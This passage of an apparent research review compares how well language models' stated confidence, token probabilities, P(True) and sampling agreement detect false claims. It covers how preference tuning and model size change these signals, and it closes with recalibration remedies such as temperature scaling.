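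| | Odds of 10 against 7, before | Odds of 10 against 7, after | Number written, before | Number written, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True claim | 2 | 14.8 | 10 | 10 |
| False claim | 0.5 | 3.7 | 7 | 10 |

The probabilities of the two numbers still distinguish the claims, even though the written numbers don't. A bias unrelated to truth can therefore damage the ranking as well as the calibration.

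Leng and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared the SFT and preference-tuned versions of two models on common-sense questions. One model was tuned with DPO and the other with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RLHF algorithm. The SFT versions stated confidence levels across much of the scale, while the tuned versions mostly stated levels near the top. In their own training runs on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, PPO generally improved accuracy but raised the ECE of stated confidence and lowered its AUROC.

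The reward models' bias toward high confidence scores can't fully explain those runs, because the training prompts didn't ask for a score and so there were none to reward. The explanation also requires that the reward models reward assured wording in general and that the tuned model carries this over to numbers. This is plausible, but the test with appended scores doesn't show it. When Leng and colleagues ran PPO with some prompts that did ask for a score, correcting the reward model's bias reduced the calibration error, so the bias does matter when training includes such prompts.

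### Tuned and base models compared

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on eight classification tasks. Each model chose an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the study compared that number with the probability the model gave to its chosen answer.

| Average over models | Base | Tuned |
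|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated confidence and option probability | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between the two | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

The tuned models usually stated higher confidence, and their calibration was clearly worse. Their stated confidence correlated more strongly with their own probabilities, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.054). Even a real increase wouldn't show that tuned models had become better at spotting their errors, because the correlation doesn't measure agreement with the truth.

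The prompts also differed. The base models saw two worked examples with confidence scores, while the tuned models got instructions about the format. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's own scores bunched together when the example scores were identical and rose when the example scores were very high. Part of the base models' advantage may therefore come from well-chosen examples. Criticism, praise and even irrelevant text in the prompt also raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with the option probabilities.

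*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* includes another matched comparison, on six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model rated all four options of MMLU questions, one at a time. The average ECE rose from 0.10 in the base models to 0.29 in the tuned models for P(True), and from 0.39 to 0.61 for stated percentages. An ECE of 0.61 is not very far from the 0.75 that a model would score if it were completely sure every option was correct, since three of every four options were wrong.

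Neither study reports how well these signals rank right answers above wrong ones, so their results don't contradict those of Mahaut and colleagues, who measured only ranking. Tuning could make a model better at separating true statements from false ones while also making it too confident about both. However, the lower AUROC after PPO suggests that the improvement in ranking comes mainly from learning to follow instructions, and that preference tuning may reverse some of it.

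### A few round numbers

Models state their confidence much more coarsely than a 0 to 100 scale allows. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six tuned models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for confidence on this scale. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its replies. GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95 on 42% of the questions and got 85% of those right. Gemini gave 100 on 68% of the questions and got 79% of those right.

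More than two-thirds of Gemini's answers tie at the top score. Someone who has time to check half of the answers therefore can't set a threshold that selects the less certain half.

It is less clear how much ranking information survives. Dai and Wang report an AUROC of 0.79 for Gemini, but its overall accuracy was 78%, so the answers it scored at 100 were hardly more likely to be right than the rest. In a single pool of answers, those figures would limit AUROC to about 0.57 even if the lower-scored answers were ranked perfectly. Averaging over three datasets may explain some of the discrepancy, but the AUROC figures warrant caution.

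The models also seem to give certain numbers more often than others, regardless of the scale. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale from 0 to 60, the replies stayed clustered near the top. A model that adjusted its replies to the scale would have spread them over the new range. P(True) largely avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to write a number.

### Judging a claim inside or outside its passage

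A claim can be checked in the conversation where the model wrote it or in a new one. The choice matters because models are more confident in an answer that appears to be their own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* presented the same answer to the same question either as the model's reply or as part of the user's message. The table gives the average increase in confidence when the answer appeared as the model's own.

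| | P(True) | Percentage | Words, from "very low" to "very high" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The effect varied a lot between models. For percentages, it was 0.35 in Qwen3 30B but less than 0.02 in Llama 3.1 70B. It also appeared on mathematics problems and questions with free-form answers.

The increase in confidence seems to have been especially large for some wrong answers, which got almost no confidence when attributed to the user but up to 60% when attributed to the model itself. A uniform increase would harm only calibration, but this uneven one would also narrow the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. Confidence may therefore have become worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones, although the paper doesn't report AUROC.

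For a claim in a biography, these results favour asking in a new conversation, with the claim in the user's message. The claim then has to make sense on its own, so "She has won 20 of them" becomes "Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards", and rewording can change the score. When Kim and Kang replaced one accepted form of a correct trivia answer with the dataset's standard form, stated confidence rose by 0.15 on average where the two forms differed. A claim may also be harder to judge without the surrounding text. One should at least present all the claims in the same way, since a difference in score between a claim rated inside its passage and one rated outside it would reflect the framing as well as the model's confidence.

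A new conversation doesn't make the model an independent judge, either. Kim and Kang didn't tell the models who had written each answer, but on questions a model had got wrong, it still gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one, and 0.044 more than another model's wrong answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) found a similar preference on questions about medical images, especially when the model's own answer was wrong. If a model has learned the wrong number of Grammys, it will probably judge that number correct in any conversation. This fits the thesis of *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026).

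*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) includes a small test on claims inside a passage. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each of 20 people and stated its confidence in each claim in the same reply. Claude Sonnet 5 then checked the claims against Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers overturned 15 of these labels after checking them by hand.

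This left 83 supported claims, five false ones and 12 that the evidence couldn't settle. Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the false ones, with an AUROC of 0.88. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because each false claim accounts for a fifth of the pairs used to calculate the AUROC. The model also wasn't asked about the same claims in a new conversation, so the experiment can't show which method works better.

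### Does stated confidence beat token probability?

*Just Ask for Calibration* is usually cited for the view that, after RLHF, a model's stated confidence is better calibrated than its probabilities. The paper tested five tuned models, most of them available only through interfaces that didn't reveal token probabilities. It therefore sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that gave the most common answer in place of a probability. In this report, that share is called sampling agreement, so the paper mostly compares stated confidence with sampling agreement rather than token probability.

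The table gives the results for three of the models, first for agreement and then for stated confidence. The paper's AUC is the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of answers kept, with the most confident answers kept first. Unlike AUROC, it depends on accuracy as well as ranking.

| Model and dataset | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 → 0.024 | 0.950 → 0.937 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 → 0.201 | 0.820 → 0.843 |
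| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 → 0.350 | 0.462 → 0.622 |
| Claude 1, TriviaQA | 0.074 → 0.049 | 0.915 → 0.839 |
| Claude 1, SciQ | 0.216 → 0.265 | 0.786 → 0.663 |
| Claude 1, TruthfulQA | 0.432 → 0.440 | 0.418 → 0.411 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TriviaQA | 0.151 → 0.071 | 0.865 → 0.793 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, SciQ | 0.266 → 0.196 | 0.707 → 0.648 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat, TruthfulQA | 0.405 → 0.386 | 0.407 → 0.502 |

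Stated confidence was better calibrated than the agreement method for GPT-4 and Llama 2 on every dataset, but for Claude 1 on only one. Its AUC was lower for Claude 1 on all three datasets and for Llama 2 on two. Some of these lower scores may come from the answers themselves, because the agreement method used the most common of ten answers, which is often more accurate than a single one. The paper therefore supports the claim that stated confidence is better calibrated in some models, but not that it is generally better at finding errors.

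Kim and Kang made the comparison with actual token probabilities and found that the result depends heavily on how one measures them. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when computing its token probability. The table gives averages over five tuned models and four datasets.

| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability |
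|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| The question and a request for a short answer | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| The original request for an answer and a probability | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70, which clearly beat token probability in the first row but lost to it in the last. The better signal clearly changed between these two contexts in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Larger models, up to 72 billion parameters, showed the same sensitivity to context.

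Most of the difference comes from asking for a short answer, not from asking for a probability. A tuned model would probably start its reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so it would assign a low likelihood to a two-word answer even if it has high confidence in the fact.

In these models, stated confidence was less well calibrated than token probability in the first and last rows. Its average ECE was 0.43, compared with 0.31 for token probability in both rows. Despite the equal ECE, token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and too high after the original request.

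For claims in a long answer, the natural signal to use is the token probability the model gave while writing. In the last row, which uses this signal, token probability ranked answers slightly better than stated confidence did. So there is no good reason to assume that stated confidence is the better signal after tuning, particularly for ranking. But these were short answers, and when a claim is spread over a long sentence, its token probabilities vary more for reasons unrelated to whether the claim is true.

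The evidence is also mixed on whether stated confidence works better than sampling agreement. Meyer and colleagues tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 trivia questions and found that stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, respectively. Agreement with three further answers reached only 0.77 and 0.79, partly because it can take just four values. All three further answers repeated the error in four of DeepSeek's nine mistakes and two of Sonnet's eight. The exact figures are uncertain because the models made so few mistakes. Müller and colleagues found nearly the opposite for calibration on science questions, where only agreement was reliable.

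### Reasoning models

When a model reasons before answering, the reasoning may raise grounds for doubt that affect the confidence it states. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared five reasoning models with six chat models. In the main test, LifeEval, the model is given a person's sex and minimum age, predicts their age at death, and states the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables give the correct probability, so the test doesn't depend on whether a single guess happened to be right.

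| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of being right | 54% | 53% |
| Stated confidence | 54% | 67% |
| ECE | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Correlation of stated confidence with actual probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated confidences that are multiples of 5% | 61% | 91% |

The reasoning models were much better calibrated than the chat models, although their predictions were hardly more accurate. But the chat group included older and smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 3 and Llama 3.1 8B, so reasoning training isn't the only difference between the groups. LifeEval also suits reasoning unusually well, because a model can work out the probability from what it knows about life expectancy, whereas it can't work out in the same way whether it has correctly remembered a fact such as a number of Grammys.

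Stated confidence also changed too little with difficulty. Across all 11 models, it averaged 34% for predictions within one year, when the actual probability was 10%. For predictions within 20 years, it averaged 81%, when the actual probability was 92%. If the same holds for biographies, stated confidence will be most inflated for obscure facts, where errors are probably most common.

Other work is less favourable to reasoning models. Wang and colleagues report that large reasoning models are overconfident and mostly state confidence values within a narrow range. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) had models check their own multiple-choice answers. These self-checks ranked answers better than average token log-probability did in several models, but they were weak or harmful in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small model trained on a reasoning model's output. *Calibration Drift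 Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes that longer reasoning makes a model's text more consistent with itself, which raises its stated confidence whether or not the answer improves.

The result may also depend on when the model states its confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that confidence stated before reasoning estimates whether the model can solve the question, while confidence stated afterwards estimates whether the particular answer is right. Only the second applies to a claim the model has already written, but it would be less accurate if faulty reasoning had raised the model's confidence in a wrong answer.

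## How model size changes the ranking of the signals

In small tuned models, sampling agreement ranks the claims in a long answer much better than the model's own confidence rating. As models grow, the rating improves and agreement gets slightly worse, and the two are about equal in some large models. This pattern comes from one experiment on open models, and tests on commercial models and multiple-choice questions reproduce it only in part.

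### Seven models on three kinds of long answer

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* tested seven tuned models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. The models wrote biographies of 500 people (Bios), answered 1,140 questions on 38 topics (LongFact), and described 7,917 things that users had asked chatbots about (WildHallu).

Agreement is the share of 20 further answers that supported a claim, as judged by Llama 3 8B. Answers that didn't mention the claim counted against it. For the self-rating, each model was given the topic and one of its own claims, and rated its confidence in the claim from 0 to 10. The table gives the AUROC for agreement first, then for the self-rating.

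| Model | Bios | LongFact | WildHallu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.831 / 0.711 | 0.773 / 0.669 | 0.820 / 0.798 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.825 / 0.732 | 0.737 / 0.742 | 0.783 / 0.812 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.819 / 0.650 | 0.801 / 0.679 | 0.813 / 0.681 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.798 / 0.708 | 0.763 / 0.726 | 0.778 / 0.729 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.838 / 0.642 | 0.819 / 0.626 | 0.825 / 0.704 |
| Qwen2 57B | 0.823 / 0.693 | 0.783 / 0.713 | 0.817 / 0.772 |
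| Qwen2 72B | 0.834 / 0.716 | 0.766 / 0.771 | 0.777 / 0.792 |

On LongFact, agreement is clearly the better signal in Llama 3 8B, but the self-rating is slightly better in the 70B model. The order also flips on WildHallu, and it flips on both datasets between Qwen2 7B and 72B. On Bios, agreement stays well ahead at every size. In the Mistral family, agreement stays ahead on all three datasets.

*Atomic Calibration* doesn't discuss these flips, because its text on model size is about calibration. They appear only in its table, and they are small. The self-rating leads by 0.005 on LongFact in both large models, and by 0.029 and 0.015 on WildHallu. Without margins of error, it's safer to say that the signals are about equally good in these cases.

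The evidence that the gap narrows is much stronger. In all nine comparisons between the smallest and largest model of a family, the self-rating's AUROC rose and agreement's fell. Agreement's average lead shrank from 0.131 to 0.037, and about two-thirds of that change came from better self-ratings.

Mistral may be less of an exception than it looks. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion of its parameters for each token. Qwen2 57B, which uses 14 billion, doesn't show the flip either. Both models may be too small to show it if the parameters in use matter more than the total, but two models are too few to test this.

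### Calibration changes differently

*Atomic Calibration* concludes that larger models are generally better calibrated when asked to judge their claims, but that size makes little difference to the calibration of agreement. On Bios, the ECE of the self-rating fell with size from 0.268 to 0.106 in Llama 3, from 0.445 to 0.153 in Mistral and from 0.415 to 0.114 in Qwen2. The ECE of agreement hardly changed (0.100 in both Llama models), much as Nakkiran and colleagues found for base models.

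LongFact is an exception to the first conclusion. On this dataset, the self-rating's ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.042 in Llama 3 and from 0.035 to 0.061 in Qwen2, although its ranking improved a lot. Qwen2 7B has one of the lowest ECEs in the experiment but also the lowest AUROC, 0.626.

Some of the improvement on Bios may also come from larger models getting more claims right, rather than from judging their own claims better. Qwen2 7B got only about half of its biography claims right. If its ratings were too high at every level, an ECE of 0.415 means they averaged about 0.92. A larger model that gave the same ratings but got 80% of its claims right would be only 0.12 too confident on average. The paper doesn't give the larger models' accuracy, so we can't tell how much their ratings changed.

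The Brier score for agreement in Llama 3 on LongFact improved from 0.114 to 0.093 while the AUROC fell. A model that makes fewer false claims has fewer chances to be confidently wrong, so its Brier score can improve even if the signal gets worse at detecting the false claims that remain.

### Do small models lack the knowledge or fail to report it?

The researchers suggest that larger models give better self-ratings because they are better at judging answers in general. Kadavath and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since P(True) was more useful for evaluating a model's own short answers in larger models.

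But small models also seem to have trouble turning a judgement into a number. *Atomic Calibration* measured P(True) in the three smallest models, giving them the same information as for the self-rating: the topic and the claim. P(True) ranked claims better than the self-rating in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The average AUROC across those combinations was 0.684 for the self-rating, 0.777 for P(True) and 0.815 for agreement.

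The largest models' self-ratings averaged 0.748, still below the small models' P(True). The comparison is rough because the two groups were tested on different claims, but it suggests that much of the improvement with size is in the written number rather than the judgement behind it. The paper doesn't report P(True) for the larger models, so we don't know whether it would also improve and stay ahead of both other signals.

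With a small open model, the practical gap between asking the model and sampling from it is therefore narrower than it looks from the self-ratings. For Llama 3 8B on WildHallu, P(True) even scored higher than agreement, 0.835 to 0.820. But P(True) was poorly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.25 and 0.36 on Bios, so it would need recalibrating before anyone read it as a probability.

The internal activations of small models also contain information about truth. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained simple classifiers on the activations of 25 models as they processed the same labelled true and false texts. The classifiers' AUROC rose from 0.86–0.91 in models below 2 billion parameters to about 0.98 at 70 billion. In three base models of about 7 billion parameters, the classifiers averaged about 0.95, compared with 0.66 for P(True).

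An advantage of this design is that every model gets the same texts. It shows that true and false texts become easier to separate inside larger models, but that small models already separate them far better than their answers reveal. However, the classifiers need labelled examples, which the other signals don't, and they may not detect a model's own errors. When Lee and colleagues applied the direction that separated true from false texts in Qwen2.5 7B to text the model had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477, no better than chance.

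### Commercial models show only half of the pattern

Bouchard and colleagues tested two pairs of commercial models, GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second model in each pair is presumably larger, though the companies don't disclose the sizes. The researchers' stated-confidence prompt offered six phrases, from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)", in steps of 20 points. The second dataset covers chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

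| Model | Agreement, AUROC | Stated confidence, AUROC | Stated confidence, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Biographies** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.59 | 0.23 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| **Science and geography** | | | |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.718 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.703 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
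| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.671 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.669 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.672 | 0.63 | 0.06 |

Agreement again ranks claims less well in the larger model of each pair. The drop is 0.050 and 0.039 on biographies but only 0.015 and 0.002 on science and geography. Stated confidence also ranks claims less well in the larger model, and agreement still ranks them better than stated confidence in all ten rows.

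The coarse scale may be part of the reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 73% of its biography claims right and had an ECE of 0.23. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 0.96, so on this scale it must have labeled at least four in five claims "almost certain", and all those claims tie. This explanation fits GPT-4o less well, because its ECE was only 0.09. The models also differ in more than size, and both Gemini models reason before answering by default, so one can't attribute the conflict with *Atomic Calibration* to the scale alone.

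Bouchard and colleagues used token probability to score only whole answers, taking the geometric mean across each answer's tokens. On biographies, this score's correlation with the share of true claims in the answer was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but close to zero for the Gemini models. On science and geography, it was 0.50 for GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for GPT-4o and zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The gaps between providers are larger than the gaps between sizes. The Gemini models' reasoning could be the cause, because reasoning before answering can push the probabilities of the answer's tokens close to 1.

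*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) used claim-conditioned probability, which is based on token probabilities, to score individual claims from five open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.62 to 0.68 on biographies and only 0.51 to 0.56 on LongFact. Agreement over five samples reached 0.82 to 0.90 on biographies and 0.66 to 0.79 on LongFact. A large model's token probabilities are evidently not a good substitute for sampling on this task. But the five models don't include a small and a large version from the same generation, so the results don't show how size affects token probability.

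The newest models in these claim-level comparisons date from 2025. The closest evidence for 2026 models is a small trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, in which stated confidence ranked Claude Sonnet 5's answers much better than agreement did. That would fit the two signals switching rank in strong models, but the answers were short and the test included no smaller Claude model.

### On multiple-choice questions, agreement improves with size

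Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Each model wrote a short explanation, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The token probability signal was the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole response. For the Qwen3 family, the researchers also drew ten more answers and measured how often they matched the first. The table gives the AUROC of each signal in the tuned models.

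| Qwen3 model | Accuracy | Agreement | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25% | 0.628 | 0.526 | 0.570 |
| 1.7B | 40% | 0.698 | 0.584 | 0.616 |
| 4B | 53% | 0.735 | 0.691 | 0.654 |
| 8B | 59% | 0.734 | 0.712 | 0.572 |
| 14B | 63% | 0.768 | 0.704 | 0.700 |
| 32B | 70% | 0.817 | 0.689 | 0.688 |

Here agreement improves with model size, whereas for claims in long text it gets worse. Stated confidence improves only up to 8 billion parameters, so agreement's lead over it is smallest in the 8B model and grows again in the larger ones.

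Differences between the tasks could explain this. Every sampled answer has to choose a letter, so none can leave the topic out, and many of the questions require calculation, where errors tend to vary more between samples. The smallest models probably get many of their right answers by luck, and no signal can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one. As a model learns to solve more of the questions, it starts to repeat its right answers across samples, while many of its wrong answers still vary.

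The results for the smallest models are less reliable. Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses on average because they couldn't extract an answer or a confidence from them. For Qwen3 0.6B, they dropped up to 5,000 of about 12,000. Failed responses also distorted another signal, in which a second model judged how much a response hedged. This signal ranked the smallest models' answers surprisingly well, mainly because the judge gave low confidence to responses that ignored the instructions, and those were usually wrong.

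Elsewhere in the study, larger models didn't always have a higher AUROC for stated confidence. In Llama 3.1 it rose from 0.599 at 8 billion parameters to 0.638 at 70 billion and 0.712 at 405 billion. But it fell from 0.740 in GPT-4o mini to 0.706 in GPT-4o, even though ECE improved from 0.286 to 0.208. AUROC also fell between these two GPT models on biographies.

OpenAI's 2024 paper on SimpleQA, its test of short factual questions, also reported that stated confidence was better calibrated in GPT-4o than in GPT-4o mini, and in o1-preview than in o1-mini, although all four models overstated their confidence. GPT-4o's stated confidence was therefore better calibrated than GPT-4o mini's in all three tests, but ranked worse in the two that also measured ranking. Better calibration in larger models therefore doesn't establish that asking a larger model for its confidence is a better way to find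 its errors.

### Tuning helped larger models' token probabilities more

The same study includes base versions of most of the Qwen3 models, so it also shows how the effect of tuning depends on size. The table gives values for the base model, then for the tuned one. The 30B model is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion parameters for each token.

| Qwen3 model | Token probability, AUROC | Token probability, ECE | Stated confidence, AUROC |
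|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.575 → 0.570 | 0.546 → 0.579 | 0.501 → 0.526 |
| 1.7B | 0.560 → 0.616 | 0.435 → 0.539 | 0.538 → 0.584 |
| 4B | 0.573 → 0.654 | 0.324 → 0.418 | 0.643 → 0.691 |
| 8B | 0.565 → 0.572 | 0.310 → 0.363 | 0.660 → 0.712 |
| 14B | 0.595 → 0.700 | 0.270 → 0.292 | 0.624 → 0.704 |
| 30B | 0.558 → 0.733 | 0.253 → 0.269 | 0.637 → 0.733 |

In Tao and colleagues' figures, tuning improved token probability's ranking in five of the six models but worsened its calibration in all six. The calibration result contradicts their conclusion that tuning improved both calibration and ranking for all their signals.

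In the base models, token probability ranked answers about equally badly at every size. In the tuned models, its ranking tended to improve with size, and tuning helped most in the 14B and 30B models. This pattern resembles Tomani and colleagues' result for Llama 2 and has the same weakness, since tuning may help mainly by making the responses more uniform.

### Why agreement could get worse in long text

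One explanation is that larger models repeat their errors more consistently. Fan and colleagues give an example in which a model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents the rest of the biography to match. The sampled biographies closely resemble each other, so the false claims get high agreement. The model gives inconsistent answers when asked about the profession in a separate conversation.

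Bouchard and colleagues provide a rough measure of repetition, the number of different claims across all the samples divided by the number of claims in one answer. A lower ratio means the samples repeat each other more. On biographies, the ratio was 3.21 for GPT-4o mini and 2.72 for GPT-4o, and 3.03 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.62 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two models with the lowest ratios, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, also had the lowest AUROCs for agreement.

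The researchers say that Gemini 2.5 Pro's lack of variety did no meaningful harm, and its agreement score on science and geography was indeed almost as good as Flash's. The ratio also counts true and false claims together, so a model that reliably recalls the same true facts would also have a low ratio, and that would do no harm.

GPT-4o's errors may be of a more stubborn kind than the invented profession. In Fan and colleagues' test on biographies, its agreement score had an AUROC of 0.732, well below the open models' 0.82 to 0.90. They also turned each claim into questions and had the model answer them outside the passage. GPT-4o's answers contradicted its claims least often, and the entropy of these answers ranked its claims worse than it did in any open model. This suggests that GPT-4o's false claims are often ones it would repeat anywhere. (Each model wrote its own questions and judged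 its own contradictions, so the comparison between models is only approximate.)

Another explanation is that larger models stop making the errors that are easiest to catch. In the made-up example below, each model writes 100 claims. The larger one has learned 20 facts that the smaller one had to guess, and nothing else differs.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| True claims, agreement 0.8 | 60 | 80 |
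| False guesses, agreement 0.2 | 30 | 10 |
| Firmly learned errors, agreement 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| AUROC of agreement | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| False claims left after deleting those below 0.5 | 10 of 70 | 10 of 90 |

The AUROC falls to chance level even though each kind of claim gets the same agreement scores as before. After filtering, the larger model's text still has a smaller share of false claims, 11% compared with 14%. A larger model can therefore have a lower AUROC even when fewer false claims reach the reader.

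This explanation fits GPT-4o, which was much more accurate on biographies than GPT-4o mini. It doesn't fit Gemini, where agreement got worse by 0.039 even though Pro was barely more accurate than Flash. The more likely cause there seems to be that Pro repeats itself more consistently.

Labelling errors could produce a similar fall without any change in the signal. Suppose the signal's real AUROC is 0.85 and the fact-checker wrongly marks 5% of true claims as false. If half of a model's claims are false, about 5% of the claims marked false are really true, and the measured AUROC is 0.83. If only a tenth are false, 31% of the claims marked false are really true, and the measured AUROC drops to 0.74. Errors of this size are realistic. When Bouchard and colleagues had GPT-4o recheck samples of claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had graded, the two models' labels matched on only 89% to 92% of the claims.

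Omissions may also become less informative as models get larger. In the three smallest models in *Atomic Calibration*, leaving out the samples that didn't mention a claim cut the average AUROC of agreement from 0.815 to 0.635. Most of the signal's power in these models therefore seems to come from whether other answers mention the claim at all. If a larger model knows more obscure facts and includes a different selection each time, a claim's absence from other answers is weaker evidence that it is false. The researchers didn't test this variant on the larger models, so this is a guess.

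None of these mechanisms would by itself improve self-ratings. Harder errors and wrong labels should lower the AUROC of every signal, so the improvement in the open models' self-ratings is, if anything, larger than it looks. Better self-judgement, or at least better reporting of it, is therefore the most convincing part of the explanation for the change in ranking.

### What a causal test would need

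Each model judges its own claims, so a change in AUROC between an 8B and a 70B model can come from the signal, the claims or both. On MMLU-Pro the models get the same questions, but this doesn't fully solve the problem because they give different answers.

A cleaner experiment would have both models rate the claims from both sets of biographies, and would check every claim against new samples from each model. If the 70B model also rated the 8B model's claims better than the 8B model did, size would have improved the rating. If agreement with the samples was a worse signal only for the 70B model's claims, whichever model supplied the samples, the cause would be that those claims are harder.

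Having each model rate both its own claims and the other's would introduce a complication, because Kim and Kang found that a model tends to be more confident in answers it would have given itself. One would therefore have to compare how both models rate the same set of claims, not just how each rates its own and the other's. Lee and colleagues' fixed texts avoid this problem, but they don't test the errors that the models actually make.

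## Ways to recover a signal that tuning has weakened

Whether a remedy works suggests what tuning did to a signal. If rescaling the scores is enough, tuning had only inflated them. If rewording the prompt makes the samples disagree again, the model was still uncertain, but repeated sampling from the original prompt had not shown it. If neither helps, the remaining option is to retrain the model. Most of the evidence on these remedies comes from short answers.

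### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The chosen T is the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy on labelled examples. A T above 1 flattens the distribution, which corrects overconfidence. With two options, as in P(True), this divides the log-odds by T. If T is 2.5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.86 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.76.

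Temperature scaling, like any recalibration of a finished score, can't separate claims that have the same score. It also can't correct overconfidence when all the samples agree, because an agreement score of 1 has infinite log-odds and stays at 1 whatever the temperature.

Kadavath and colleagues largely corrected their RLHF model's calibration with a temperature of 2.5, which suggests that tuning had mostly inflated its probabilities. The same may be true for claims in long text, but *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* doesn't test this. The researchers deliberately reported raw scores to separate each signal's effect from that of recalibration, so some of the large calibration errors in the self-ratings might be easy to remove.

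Rescaling a finished score doesn't change the answer, but sampling at a higher temperature changes the text. It also doesn't exactly undo the effect of tuning. Suppose a model gives a painter's birthplace as Ohio with probability 0.4, New York with 0.3 and New Jersey with 0.3, and tuning squares these probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises Ohio to 0.47. A temperature of 2 applied to whole answers would restore the original 0.4. But samplers apply the temperature to each token, and the first choice is between "Ohio" at 0.47 and "New" at 0.53. Applying a temperature of 2 to that choice raises Ohio to 0.49, which is further from the original 0.4.

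### Using the base model's confidence

Fitting the temperature T normally requires labels, but a base model's confidence might be able to replace them, since base models are usually well calibrated when they answer directly. This would mean giving both models the same unlabelled questions and choosing the T that brings the tuned model's confidence closest to the base model's.

But the two models don't always give the same answer. Suppose the base model has a confidence of 0.7 on 100 questions and gets 70 right. The tuned model gives the same answer on 80 of them, and 66 of those are right. On the other 20, the base model gives the tuned model's answer a probability of at most 0.3, although the tuned model may be right on half of them. Matching the tuned model's confidence to the base model's on those 20 questions would make the tuned model badly underconfident.

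Fitting T only on the 80 shared answers is therefore better. This still leaves some underconfidence, because 83% of the shared answers are right but the base model's confidence in them is only 0.7. Agreement between the two models is evidence that an answer is right, and the base model's confidence doesn't reflect that evidence.

For a long answer, one could also run the base model over the tuned model's text and use the base model's token probabilities directly. This could restore differences in claim scores that tuning has flattened, whereas adjusting the temperature can't separate tied scores. But the base model's probabilities would still reflect uncertainty about wording and about which fact comes next, so one would also need a correction such as claim-conditioned probability. The method also requires a published base model.

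### Giving entropy its own weight in preference tuning

The KL penalty in preference tuning rewards entropy and closeness to the reference model with a single weight, β. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty and give the entropy H(p) a separate weight, α. Training then maximizes

average of r(y) under p + α H(p) − β H(p, p_ref)

where H(p, p_ref) is the cross-entropy between the tuned and reference models. The optimum becomes

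p\*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Ordinary preference tuning is the case α = β. In the earlier example of an 80% majority, the odds are about a million to one at α = 0.1, about a thousand to one at α = 0.2, and four to one at α = 1, the same as the raters' own odds.

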